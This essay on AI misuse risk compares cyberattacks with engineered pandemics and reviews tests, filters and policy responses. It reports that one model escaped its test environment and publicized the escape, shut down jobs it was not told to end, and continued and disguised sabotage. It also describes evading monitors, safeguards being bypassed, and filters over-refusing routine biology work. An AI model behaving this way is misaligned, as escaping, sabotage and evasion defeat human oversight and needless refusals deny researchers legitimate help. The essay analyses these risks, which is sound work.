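| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
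| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed in every attempt | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before. The institute's chief executive said he had expected the network to hold for much longer. According to AISI, the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

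The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A customer using the public version against a real company would face more resistance. But the safeguards offer less protection than this suggests, since attackers already use cheap open models and illegal resellers of access, according to the NCSC.

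The result is strong evidence that AI can carry out a difficult break-in cheaply, but it is not evidence that AI can kill large numbers of people. Zero Energy simulates a company's network, with no patients or power stations, and AISI did not test how long an attacker could keep systems shut down or how quickly engineers would restore them. A model that broke into a thousand such networks would cause enormous expense, but the number of deaths would depend on what those networks controlled.

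### Could a cyberattack kill millions of people anyway?

The most serious objection to treating cyberattacks as the milder danger is that they could cause long failures of essential services. In the 2026 statement *Cyber chief*, the head of the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. An updated version of Claude Mythos Preview has already beaten AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, a network that runs physical machinery, in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

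Power cuts can kill people. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) linked about 90 extra deaths in New York City to the blackout of August 2003, which lasted little more than a day. Hurricane Maria caused a far longer blackout in Puerto Rico in 2017, leaving some homes without electricity for almost a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than normal died in the six months after the storm, or about 0.09% of the population. The same rate across the United States would mean roughly 300,000 deaths.

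That is a crude way to estimate the effects of a national blackout. It probably overstates them because the hurricane also wrecked homes, roads and hospitals, but also understates them because Puerto Rico received fuel, food and engineers from places that still had power. A country with no working grid might get much less help. William Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on electromagnetic attack, told lawmakers in 2008 that a novel's figure of 90% of Americans dying within a year of losing their electricity was "in the correct range". No study supports that figure, but little is known about what such an event would do.

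A cyberattack would have to keep the power off for months to cause deaths on the scale of an engineered pandemic, and that is much harder than turning it off. When hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, operators restored it within hours by working the switches by hand. *Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015) describes a much worse attack, in which damaged generators leave 93 million Americans without power. Some areas get it back within a day and others only after weeks. The report projects higher death rates and an economic loss of between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. To keep the power off for months, attackers would need to destroy heavy equipment in many places faster than engineers could replace it.

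Water is more urgent, since people can survive only a few days without it, although trucks and bottled supplies can cover a local failure. A long failure of payments could stop people from buying food and medicine. In 2024 a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which handles a large share of American medical payments, kept pharmacies and hospitals from processing claims for weeks. Nearly three-quarters of the hospitals in an American Hospital Association survey said the attack directly affected patient care. Hospitals kept operating partly because the insurer that owned Change Healthcare lent billions of dollars to doctors and hospitals, and because cash and other payment systems still worked.

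An attack that disabled power, water and payments together would remove many of these substitutes. The most likely attacker would be a state at war, because it might have the patience to prepare and a reason to want lasting damage. The death toll could reach the hundreds of thousands and conceivably the millions. Righetti counts any outbreak with more than 10,000 deaths as an epidemic, so the worst cyberattack could be deadlier than many biological attacks. It would still be less catastrophic than the worst engineered pandemic.

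Another objection is that hacking ability could help an AI system escape human control. A system trying to avoid shutdown might break into computers to copy itself or to gain money and computing power, which could contribute to a catastrophe far larger than a blackout. Martin reported that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, mostly by basic means. Loss of control is a good reason to take cyber capability seriously, but it isn't misuse, because no person would intend the harm. The objection also leaves open how an escaped system would hurt people. Someone worried about loss of control should name it directly, since a story about criminals and a hospital would not bring it to mind.

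A cyberattack could also contribute to a biological disaster, in which case the two worst cases would partly be the same event.

### Could an engineered pandemic end humanity?

People who rank biology first sometimes warn of human extinction, not just millions of deaths. No pandemic in recorded history has come close to that. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and Europe recovered. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and some communities live in remote places or would isolate themselves once they heard of the outbreak. Survivors might struggle to rebuild, but that is a different and less certain route to extinction than the disease itself.

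*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* takes these doubts further than many sceptics do. It says humanity currently has roughly zero ability to make an extinction-level pathogen, because even a leading scientist lacks the necessary knowledge. It still considers biology the greatest extinction risk apart from superintelligent AI. It argues that humanity will probably gain this knowledge within a hundred years, and that AI might compress that century of research into a decade. Safeguards on chatbots would not prevent this, since the danger would come from general scientific progress.

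One commenter disagreed about the present, guessing that some states have had the ability for decades but no reason to use it. Others objected that AI would speed up defences too. The post answers that a risk that starts at zero can only rise, however good the defences are. That is true, but it doesn't show that the risk would become large.

Forecasters also disagree about the size of the risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.01%, while specialists in biological risk put it at 1%. The two groups were much closer on the chance that such a pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity, which superforecasters put at 0.8% and the specialists at 3%.

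Cyberattacks are still less catastrophic than engineered pandemics even if the sceptics are right to doubt that a pandemic could cause human extinction. COVID-19 killed more people than a months-long American blackout probably would, and nobody had designed it to do harm. Their doubts weaken the claim that an engineered pandemic would be catastrophic for humanity as a whole. Tens of millions of deaths would be one of the worst events in history, but civilisation has survived such losses before. The evidence that misuse of biology could kill millions is much better than the evidence that it could kill everyone.

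### Equal expected harm and unequal worst cases

A cyberattack can match a pandemic in expected harm and still be the smaller threat to humanity. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a biological attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people, while a cyberattack has a 1 in 10 chance and would kill 100 people and cost $100 billion. Deaths and money can be added together by valuing each life at $10 million, slightly more than the figure Righetti uses.

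| | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Harm if it happens | 10 million deaths | 100 deaths and $100 billion |
| Expected deaths each year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Expected financial loss each year | Left out | $10 billion |
| The loss converted into deaths | Left out | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Chance of at least one attack in ten years | 0.1% | 65% |

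The totals are almost equal, but this depends on valuing a life at $10 million. At $5 million, the cyberattack's total roughly doubles to 2,010, and at $20 million it falls to 510. The biological column also omits economic losses. If the pandemic cost $10 trillion, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year, equivalent to another 100 deaths at $10 million per life.

Ten million deaths, about one person in 800, would not by itself threaten humanity's future, but an attack of this type could be far worse than average. If one in every thousand such attacks killed everybody, the yearly chance of extinction would be one in ten million. Counting only people now alive, that would add about 800 expected deaths a year to the biological total of 1,000, nearly doubling it. Anyone who also counts the generations who would never be born will think the extinction risk matters far more than everything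 else in the table. Someone who thinks no pathogen could cause extinction can leave the total at 1,000. The cyber column has no similar extinction risk, since a larger cyberattack mostly causes larger financial losses.

These differences are lost when a rule equates a sum of money with a number of deaths. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which implies about $20 million per casualty. The survey by Saeri and colleagues uses a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies only $100,000 per life. At the example's $10 million per life, a million deaths would correspond to $10 trillion.

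If the hypothetical cyberattack cost slightly more than $100 billion, it would count as a catastrophe in that survey. Experts who believed the example's figures would then report a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe from cyberattacks and a 0.01% chance from biology. Cyberattacks would look a thousand times more dangerous, even though their expected harm is the same and their worst case is far smaller.

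A low threshold that combines deaths and financial losses is a poor way to rank dangers, though it is reasonable for deciding when a company must act, because a government may want to prevent both a billion-dollar theft and fifty deaths. The Binance theft was more than six times California's financial threshold, while COVID-19 exceeded the threshold for deaths several hundred thousand times over. To compare such events, a survey would need separate questions about deaths and money, each with several levels, and another about harm from which humanity could not recover.

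## What is lost when bioterrorism stands for all AI misuse?

An engineered pandemic may be a poor example of AI misuse in general, even if it is the worst case. Critics say that relying on this example leaves gaps in defence, hinders biologists, erodes public trust and misrepresents AI risk as a whole. Some of these criticisms are stronger than others, and fixing one problem can make another worse.

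### Attackers and weapons the story leaves out

In a February 2026 article for Time, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson argue that AI companies and their advisers concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and pay far less attention to states and organised groups. Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, and Nelson studies biotechnology and AI at a British think tank. They also object that tests about viruses reveal little about other weapons. Making a nerve agent or a homemade bomb takes different steps, so a model that is weak at virology could still help someone build a bomb.

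Such attacks would kill fewer people than a pandemic, but Hersman and Nelson consider them more probable. They also think a smaller plot can be an early warning, because someone who asks about chemicals or explosives today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". They give no example, though Aum Shinrikyo worked on both biological and chemical weapons.

What is known about terrorists' use of AI supports the complaint. The former Boko Haram members whom Antonia Juelich interviewed had used AI to design explosives, not germs. Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel also describes a 2022 experiment in which scientists set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic compounds instead of safe ones. Within hours it had generated thousands of candidates. Many of them might be unstable or impossible to make, so the list is far from a weapon. But the program was a specialised research tool, and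 someone who had only heard a story about a man and a chatbot would not think of such tools.

The man in the story is also less educated than many real terrorists. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees.

Mauroni doubts that a loner could make a virus, and he is no more worried about states or terrorist groups. He sees no reason for Russia, China, North Korea or Iran to design a new biological weapon with AI when older ones would work, and he challenges those who warn about terrorist groups to name one with such goals. His argument is fair for novel germs but weaker for explosives, which terrorists already use regularly, and for states that might want AI to speed up ordinary weapons research.

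American government policy may instead pay too little attention to bioterrorism. Nabi (2026) argues in *Biodefense Blind Spot* that it prepares mainly for natural outbreaks. Health agencies look for variants of known germs in samples from patients, whereas catching a deliberate attack early would require monitoring orders for DNA and laboratory equipment. The 2022 National Biodefense Strategy acknowledges weapons programmes in four countries, but according to Nabi it never discusses how to identify who was behind an attack. If the bioterrorism example had driven government budgets, one would expect more money for finding attackers. Mauroni defends the present priorities, arguing that a natural pandemic is much more likely.

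### What the companies test

Companies publish a report called a system card with each major model. Two cards from September 2026 largely support the complaint about chemical weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists ten tests under "Biological and Chemical Capabilities", all about biology, including two that the company is retiring. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological threats because they could be more severe, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category.

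The five automated tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 are also all biological. For chemistry, the company relies on experts who work through an attack scenario with the model and rate how much it helped. Two experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Ratings from a few experts who disagree this much are a poor substitute for a standard test.

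Neither company's chemical and biological assessment covers explosives. OpenAI checks whether its models respond safely to people planning violence, but that doesn't measure what the models are capable of.

Safeguards can cover a risk that developers don't test for. OpenAI's biology results led it to treat Astra as "High" risk for chemical weapons too, and Anthropic applies the same filters and access controls to biological and chemical weapons. If models always become dangerous in biology before chemistry, the biology tests will trigger protection early enough for both. The method fails if a model becomes dangerous in chemistry first, and nobody can find that out without testing chemistry.

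Companies may also run tests they don't publish, so outsiders can't be sure that a test missing from a report was never run. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports and found them all weak on giving examples of test material and listing the conditions of each test. Some outsiders have done their own testing. Bergen reports that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third of the models gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack. Bergen does not break these results down by type of weapon.

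Hersman and Nelson's complaint about attackers is harder to defend than their complaint about weapons. A master's thesis, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026), collected every description of an attacker in the safety frameworks of 12 companies. Anthropic's rules on chemical and biological weapons cover both people with basic technical training and "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Meta's cover attackers from small unskilled cells to well-resourced groups of experts, and OpenAI's mention both novices and experts. Amazon's mention only a non-expert. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker.

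No company in Zhang's survey names a state as the attacker in its rules on these weapons. Google DeepMind names "well-resourced state actors", but in connection with cyberattacks. Companies do consider states in practice. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

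### Biologists who cannot get an answer

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a filter blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to Opus 5, a less capable model. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026), the blocking became a running joke, and one observer said that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Anthropic knew the filter would frustrate legitimate users, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), but went ahead because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone else.

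In August Anthropic retrained the filter, which cut switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Patients, students and doctors gained the most. Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development because it still hands questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, compared refusals across models in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* (2026). Fourteen specialists wrote one set of 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and another of 46 fictional tasks that looked like research but concealed a hazard. The testers gave both sets to 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it.

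| | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Routine research | 7% | 74% |
| Concealed hazards | 1% | 62% |

Nearly every combination refused routine research more often than hazardous tasks. Most refusals came from automatic filters, which block a request before the model processes it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 itself refused only 4% of the routine tasks, but its filter blocked another 40%. The filters seem to react to words such as "pathogen", which are common in routine research.

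The test exaggerates this contrast because the specialists deliberately kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks. The percentages therefore don't measure how often models refuse working biologists, or how well the filters stop an attacker who asks openly. They suggest that a careful attacker may have less trouble than an honest scientist. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok did slightly better when LatchBio asked them to judge whether a task was safe instead of performing it, correctly rejecting between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazards, up from 13%.

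Some companies manage the trade-off better than others. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 safeguards* found one model that scored above 50% both at refusing hazards and at answering routine questions. A model can pass that threshold and still answer many hazardous requests and fail to answer many routine ones.

Refusals may do the most harm to scientists with few other resources. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post by a user on OpenAI's forum, describes more than a year of refusals of routine work and argues that they do particular harm in Brazil and other countries where laboratories and specialist software are already scarce. This is one person's complaint, but companies have noticed that they may lose customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted the founder of a company that routes requests between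 models, who said interruptions were one reason its users wanted to depend less on Claude. Anthropic was also cutting back its interruptions of cybersecurity work, so biologists were not the only people affected.

Anthropic's main answer for professionals is to check who they are, through a verification programme that gives life scientists looser safeguards on several models. *Expanding support for scientists* adds that the company is working with the American government on access to its strongest models and has enrolled the first participants. Such vetting is easiest for people at well-known institutions, so it may not help the user who wrote about Brazil much.

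Nobody appears to have measured whether the restrictions have delayed any treatment, but the GovAI estimate of about 12,000 extra deaths a year from AI coaching without safeguards gives a sense of how large a delay would matter. If safeguards prevented all of those deaths but delayed by one year a drug that saves 12,000 lives a year, the delay would cancel out a year of protection. The actual harm from delays is probably much smaller, since blocked scientists can still use Opus 5 and other companies' models.

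Fear of lone terrorists probably does not explain the remaining restrictions either. Anthropic explains them by citing sophisticated attackers who disguise dangerous work as research, and an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A company worried only about untrained loners could allow professional virology work, because an untrained person would struggle to ask the right questions or use the answers. Companies that take states and experts more seriously, as Hersman and Nelson want, have a reason to restrict the work that biologists most want help with.

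### Repeated warnings and public trust

The blog post *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023) follows up every citation about biological risk in a GovAI policy paper, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. The post sets two conditions for taking the danger seriously. A model must provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and lack of that information must be a major obstacle to making a weapon. If nearly all the difficulty lies in something else, such as getting materials, a chatbot can remove only a small part of it.

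1a3orn found that none of the citations met these conditions, and called the result an "illusion of evidence". Some citations overstated their sources. The policy paper, for example, cited OpenAI as evidence that GPT-4 could re-engineer harmful compounds, but OpenAI had written only that the model could do this with some compounds already available online. Statements from Anthropic gave the company's conclusions without the data. Most of the rest depended on an exercise with no control group, so nobody could tell whether the participants would have done as well with a search engine.

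In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, one of the policy paper's co-authors accepted the criticism of the cited literature. An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity group whose work 1a3orn had criticised, agreed that none of the papers showed that existing models increased the risk. But others pointed out that the policy paper had said in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were too risky. 1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention in the post to the difference between current and future models.

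The SecureBio employee also defended the field's reticence, arguing that researchers may have evidence too dangerous to publish, such as a realistic way for an amateur to make a deadly virus. 1a3orn replied that an organisation that wants new laws on the basis of secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach" in the reasoning it does show. Outsiders cannot tell whether secret evidence is sound, and the employee acknowledged that a person could misread a dangerous example.

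Researchers have since run the controlled trials that 1a3orn said were missing, and the results were partly reassuring. Some of the critics' fears have not come true either. One commenter thought it quite possible that within two years, because of biological risk, governments would ban open models that were better than GPT-4 at anything. By early 2026, according to Zhang, open models were matching or beating much newer closed ones on some tests.

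Doubts about bioterrorism warnings predate chatbots. *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* (2017) traces the argument behind these warnings back to debates about genetic engineering in the 1970s. The argument is that evil people exist, that some new technology will make it easier and cheaper for them to create a dangerous germ in secret, and that they will therefore probably do it. Writers only have to change the name of the technology, and they often reuse the same few examples.

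The article accepts that such a warning can justify caution about a particular technology. It objects to invoking mass death to make an argument look more important than other people's work, or as a "bogeyman" to frighten people into accepting a policy such as wider surveillance. Almost any loss of privacy looks minor compared with human extinction.

*The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* also argues that the worst outcomes are unlikely because governments would clamp down after the first serious attack, so terrorists would have to go from almost no success to a catastrophe in one step. This is reasonable for weapons that kill only where an attacker uses them, but less reassuring for a contagious virus, because the first successful attack could itself be the catastrophe.

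Past false alarms show that people tend to overstate this danger, but they don't prove that the next warning is false. In the fable that gave the article its title, the wolf does eventually come, but by then the villagers have stopped listening because of the earlier false alarms.

Bergen's account of the Iraq War describes the opposite problem, in which officials believed a warning too readily. The anthrax letters of October 2001 contained Islamist slogans and seemed to show that terrorists now had weapons of mass destruction. The CIA then learned that Usama bin Ladin had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who had drawn him a rough sketch of a bomb. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. The FBI eventually concluded that an American government researcher had sent the letters, and al-Qaeda's supposed nuclear material was very likely radioactive waste.

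By then the United States had invaded Iraq to keep Saddam Hussein from giving such weapons to terrorists. In Bergen's words, the war produced the connection "it was supposed to prevent". It pushed some of Saddam's former officials into an alliance with al-Qaeda, and the group that emerged went on to build crude chemical bombs.

Bergen nonetheless concludes that the present warning is different. Terrorists failed in the past because the technical barriers were high, and AI may be lowering them. In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses. These infect bacteria and are harmless to people, but they show that AI can design a working virus from scratch. Bergen also quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

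The two cases also differ in their evidence. The claims about Iraq rested on false statements by defectors, which the public could not check. Much of the evidence about AI and bioterrorism is in published trials and system cards, and some of it contradicts the companies' own fears. The proposed remedies, such as filters and checks on DNA orders, would also do far less damage than a war if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. The comparison with Iraq fits best when a company asks the public to trust a conclusion but withholds the evidence.

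### What people learn about AI from a story about a virus

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the comparison with biology misleads people about how AI could go wrong. A pathogen has to attack bodies, which have evolved defences and which scientists understand better every year. AI could do harm through computer networks, courts, governments, markets and power systems, few of which were built to withstand attack.

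Countries also have far more experience with disease than with AI. They have vaccines, a treaty against biological weapons, and rules about which illnesses doctors must report and to whom. When Manheim wrote, AI had very few comparable safeguards, and many AI researchers opposed the kind of safety rules that biologists would accept to protect their own health. The contrast is somewhat smaller now that the European Union and California require AI companies to have safety frameworks.

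Commenters replied that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and that immunology is much less well understood than Manheim implied. A more basic objection was that whether an analogy is good depends on what the speaker uses it to show. Manheim accepts narrow comparisons, such as using COVID-19 to explain why it helps to act early against something that grows exponentially. He opposes sweeping ones such as "AI poses uncontrollable risks like pathogens do".

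The virus story is an example of what someone could do with AI, not a comparison of AI to a virus, so Manheim's argument applies to it only indirectly. But people who first hear about AI risk through this story may come to think that safety means keeping a dangerous recipe away from bad people. That describes the biological problem fairly well, but it is a bad description of loss of control, where the danger comes from the AI system's own aims. Checking customers' identities would not help with that, because a system that deceives its users is dangerous even if they are all honest scientists.

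The story also makes the villain an outsider and companies and governments the protectors. It would not bring to mind a government using AI to entrench its own power, although power centralisation was the second most common worry in the survey of 272 specialists.

Some evidence suggests that misuse has drawn attention away from loss of control. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei treated misuse as the more pressing problem, and the senators focused on a biological attack. But companies' current practices show little sign of this. OpenAI reports at length on whether Astra stays within its limits, including the unwelcome finding that the model can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers tell it to. Anthropic assesses the danger of a misaligned model separately from its work on weapons. The European code of practice also requires companies to assess loss of control.

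Attention to one danger can also increase attention to another. A senator who believes that a model can guide someone through advanced virology may more readily believe that such a model could be hard to control. No one can say which effect is larger without a study of what audiences conclude from the virus story.

### Do defences against the worst case stop lesser attacks?

The best defence of the biological example is that it leads companies to build protections that also work against smaller threats. This is true of protections that don't depend on the subject of a request. Securing a model against theft, for instance, guards against whatever crime the thieves have in mind. Training a model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety rules, also helps across subjects. When OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity, the model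 refused at high rates in all three areas. Methods can also be reused, as with the similar filters Anthropic uses for biology and hacking.

Protections specific to one subject carry over much less to others. Training a filter to recognise dangerous biology questions won't teach it to recognise a plan for a bomb. Screening DNA orders can stop someone from buying part of a virus, but it does nothing about explosives or hacking. Even the general protections fail once a company lets people download a model, because users can then remove its safeguards and, as Zhang notes, the company can't monitor them or take the model back.

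Protections may also come too late. Anthropic and OpenAI apply their strongest biological protections once a model seems able to give serious help with a catastrophic weapon. Making a bomb takes less skill than making a virus, so a model may be useful to a bomber well before it reaches that threshold. Defences built for the worst case protect against lesser attacks only if a company switches them on before its models can help with those attacks. The interviews with former Boko Haram members suggest that some models were already helping with explosives.

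## What is lost when cyberattacks stand for all AI misuse?

In 2026 cyberattacks became the main example of AI misuse in Washington, after Anthropic announced a model that could break into software better than almost any person. Officials' response gives some idea of what speakers would gain and lose by replacing the virus story with a cyber one. The comparison is imperfect because officials were reacting to a working system, while the virus story is a forecast.

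### Mythos, Glasswing and Fable

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026) and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to let defenders use the model before attackers had anything similar. The company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, it extended the project to about 150 more organisations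 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, responded to the news by calling an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. President Trump had cancelled his predecessor's AI safety order on his first day in office. Fifteen months later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that his White House was preparing to vet powerful models before release. Officials suggested an approval system like the one for new drugs, then backed away within 48 hours, as Bailey (2026) recounts in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*.

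Trump signed a milder executive order on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of the same technology with filters for public use. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says the department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to act. Harvard Law Review's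 *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the order as a secret letter that effectively withdrew a technology worldwide. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's filters. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code to demonstrate an attack. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but CyberScoop's *Where’s the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* also reports that older and freely available models already had these abilities.

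Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted ordinary programming more often. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies return to Mythos 5 in late June and lifted the controls on June 30.

### What the cyber example did well

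Outsiders could check the claims about Mythos. A May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. Independent security firms examined most of them. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Within weeks, outsiders had measured how often Mythos overrated flaws. The officials who saw Casagrande's test tubes in 2023 had no comparable way to find out whether an amateur could have used the chatbot's recipe.

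People could also act on the warning. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. By late May, Glasswing's partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A hospital director can do very little about the virus story, but after hearing about Mythos can at least ask whether the hospital's software is up to date.

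Officials may have been persuaded by the demonstration rather than by the subject of cyberattacks. Security experts had warned for years that AI models were approaching this level, without much effect on the administration. Officials changed course when a company showed them a model that had already found the flaws. A speaker who only replaces a story about a virus with one about a hospital network probably won't get the same response, and a biological demonstration as convincing as Mythos might have had as much effect on the government.

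### Why the lesson may not transfer to biology

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, expects a "Bio Mythos" moment, when a model reaches a dangerous level of biological ability. It fears that governments will respond as hastily as they did to Fable, and argues that the biological threshold will be harder to recognise than the cyber one. An AI system can find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and run the attack entirely on computers, so a test can closely resemble a real attack. In biology, a person still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work. The danger depends on how much the model helps with many separate steps, and it may grow gradually over several releases.

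That growth is difficult to measure. SecureBio combines several tests into one score, which has risen over successive model generations. But some newer models score lower than older ones because their safeguards make them refuse the questions, so a falling score can reflect better safeguards rather than a weaker model. A reader of the article asked how a higher score would prove that a non-expert was more dangerous in a real laboratory. The question has some merit, because in the 2025 laboratory trial, models that had outscored virologists on written problems did not help more novices finish the work.

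Officials could improvise over Fable because their decision was reversible, and customers lost the product for less than three weeks. If officials underestimated a model that could help someone start an epidemic, they could not undo the mistake by changing who had access. SecureBio wants access for independent testers, standard tests, and a rule that keeps advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default, all in place beforehand. SecureBio builds such tests and would gain influence from this plan, but its argument for measuring these abilities in advance still holds.

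But the cyber threshold was less clear than SecureBio suggests. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the Amazon report revealed anything dangerous, and the industry had no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only after the controls took effect. Jordan Rae Kelly, who handled cyber incidents in Trump's first White House, told CyberScoop that she did not think the administration had been clear about where it drew the line. If officials struggled this much with cyber, where measurements are better, SecureBio's case for preparing early is stronger.

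The June order shows how one example can narrow policy. The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help an amateur make a biological virus might fall outside the definition. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien collect responses from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. One of its researchers wants the definition to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the ability to automate AI research, so that the government does not lose sight of those dangers.

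Officials did not widen the tests when they finalised them. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* describes the finished assessments as tests of offensive cyber ability. But the narrowing seems limited to federal policy. Fable's filters covered biology and chemistry from its release, and European rules still require companies to assess four kinds of risk.

### What the model might do by itself

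Most public discussion of Anthropic's Mythos model was about what a criminal or a hostile state could do with it. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue that policymakers should have asked what the model would do given a difficult goal, some freedom and weak limits. They write for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and draw on Anthropic's report about the model.

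An early version of Mythos escaped from a closed test environment and then posted details of the escape on public websites. Another time, the model was told to end one job, but it shut down others as well. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, it privately considered that it might be in a test. That makes testing less useful, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass and still be dangerous.

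The UK's AI Security Institute placed Mythos Preview partway through an act of sabotage to see whether it would continue. The model did so at twice the rate of its predecessors, and it often disguised what it was doing.

These results warrant some caution, because nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions and the British researchers did not see the model begin sabotage by itself. Anthropic considers Mythos its best-aligned model up to that point, meaning its behaviour best matches its developers' intentions, but also the one that carries the greatest risk from misalignment. It compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients may face more danger than a novice's because the guide takes them to harder places. Verma and Tkeshelashvili reject the comparison because people choose to climb mountains, but may come to depend on AI as airline passengers depend on an engine.

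The cyber example did not hide this problem from everyone. Within weeks of the announcement, Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* called Mythos the latest peak in a "crisis of control". The cyber example is also closer to loss of control than the virus example is, since hacking could help a system escape its developers.

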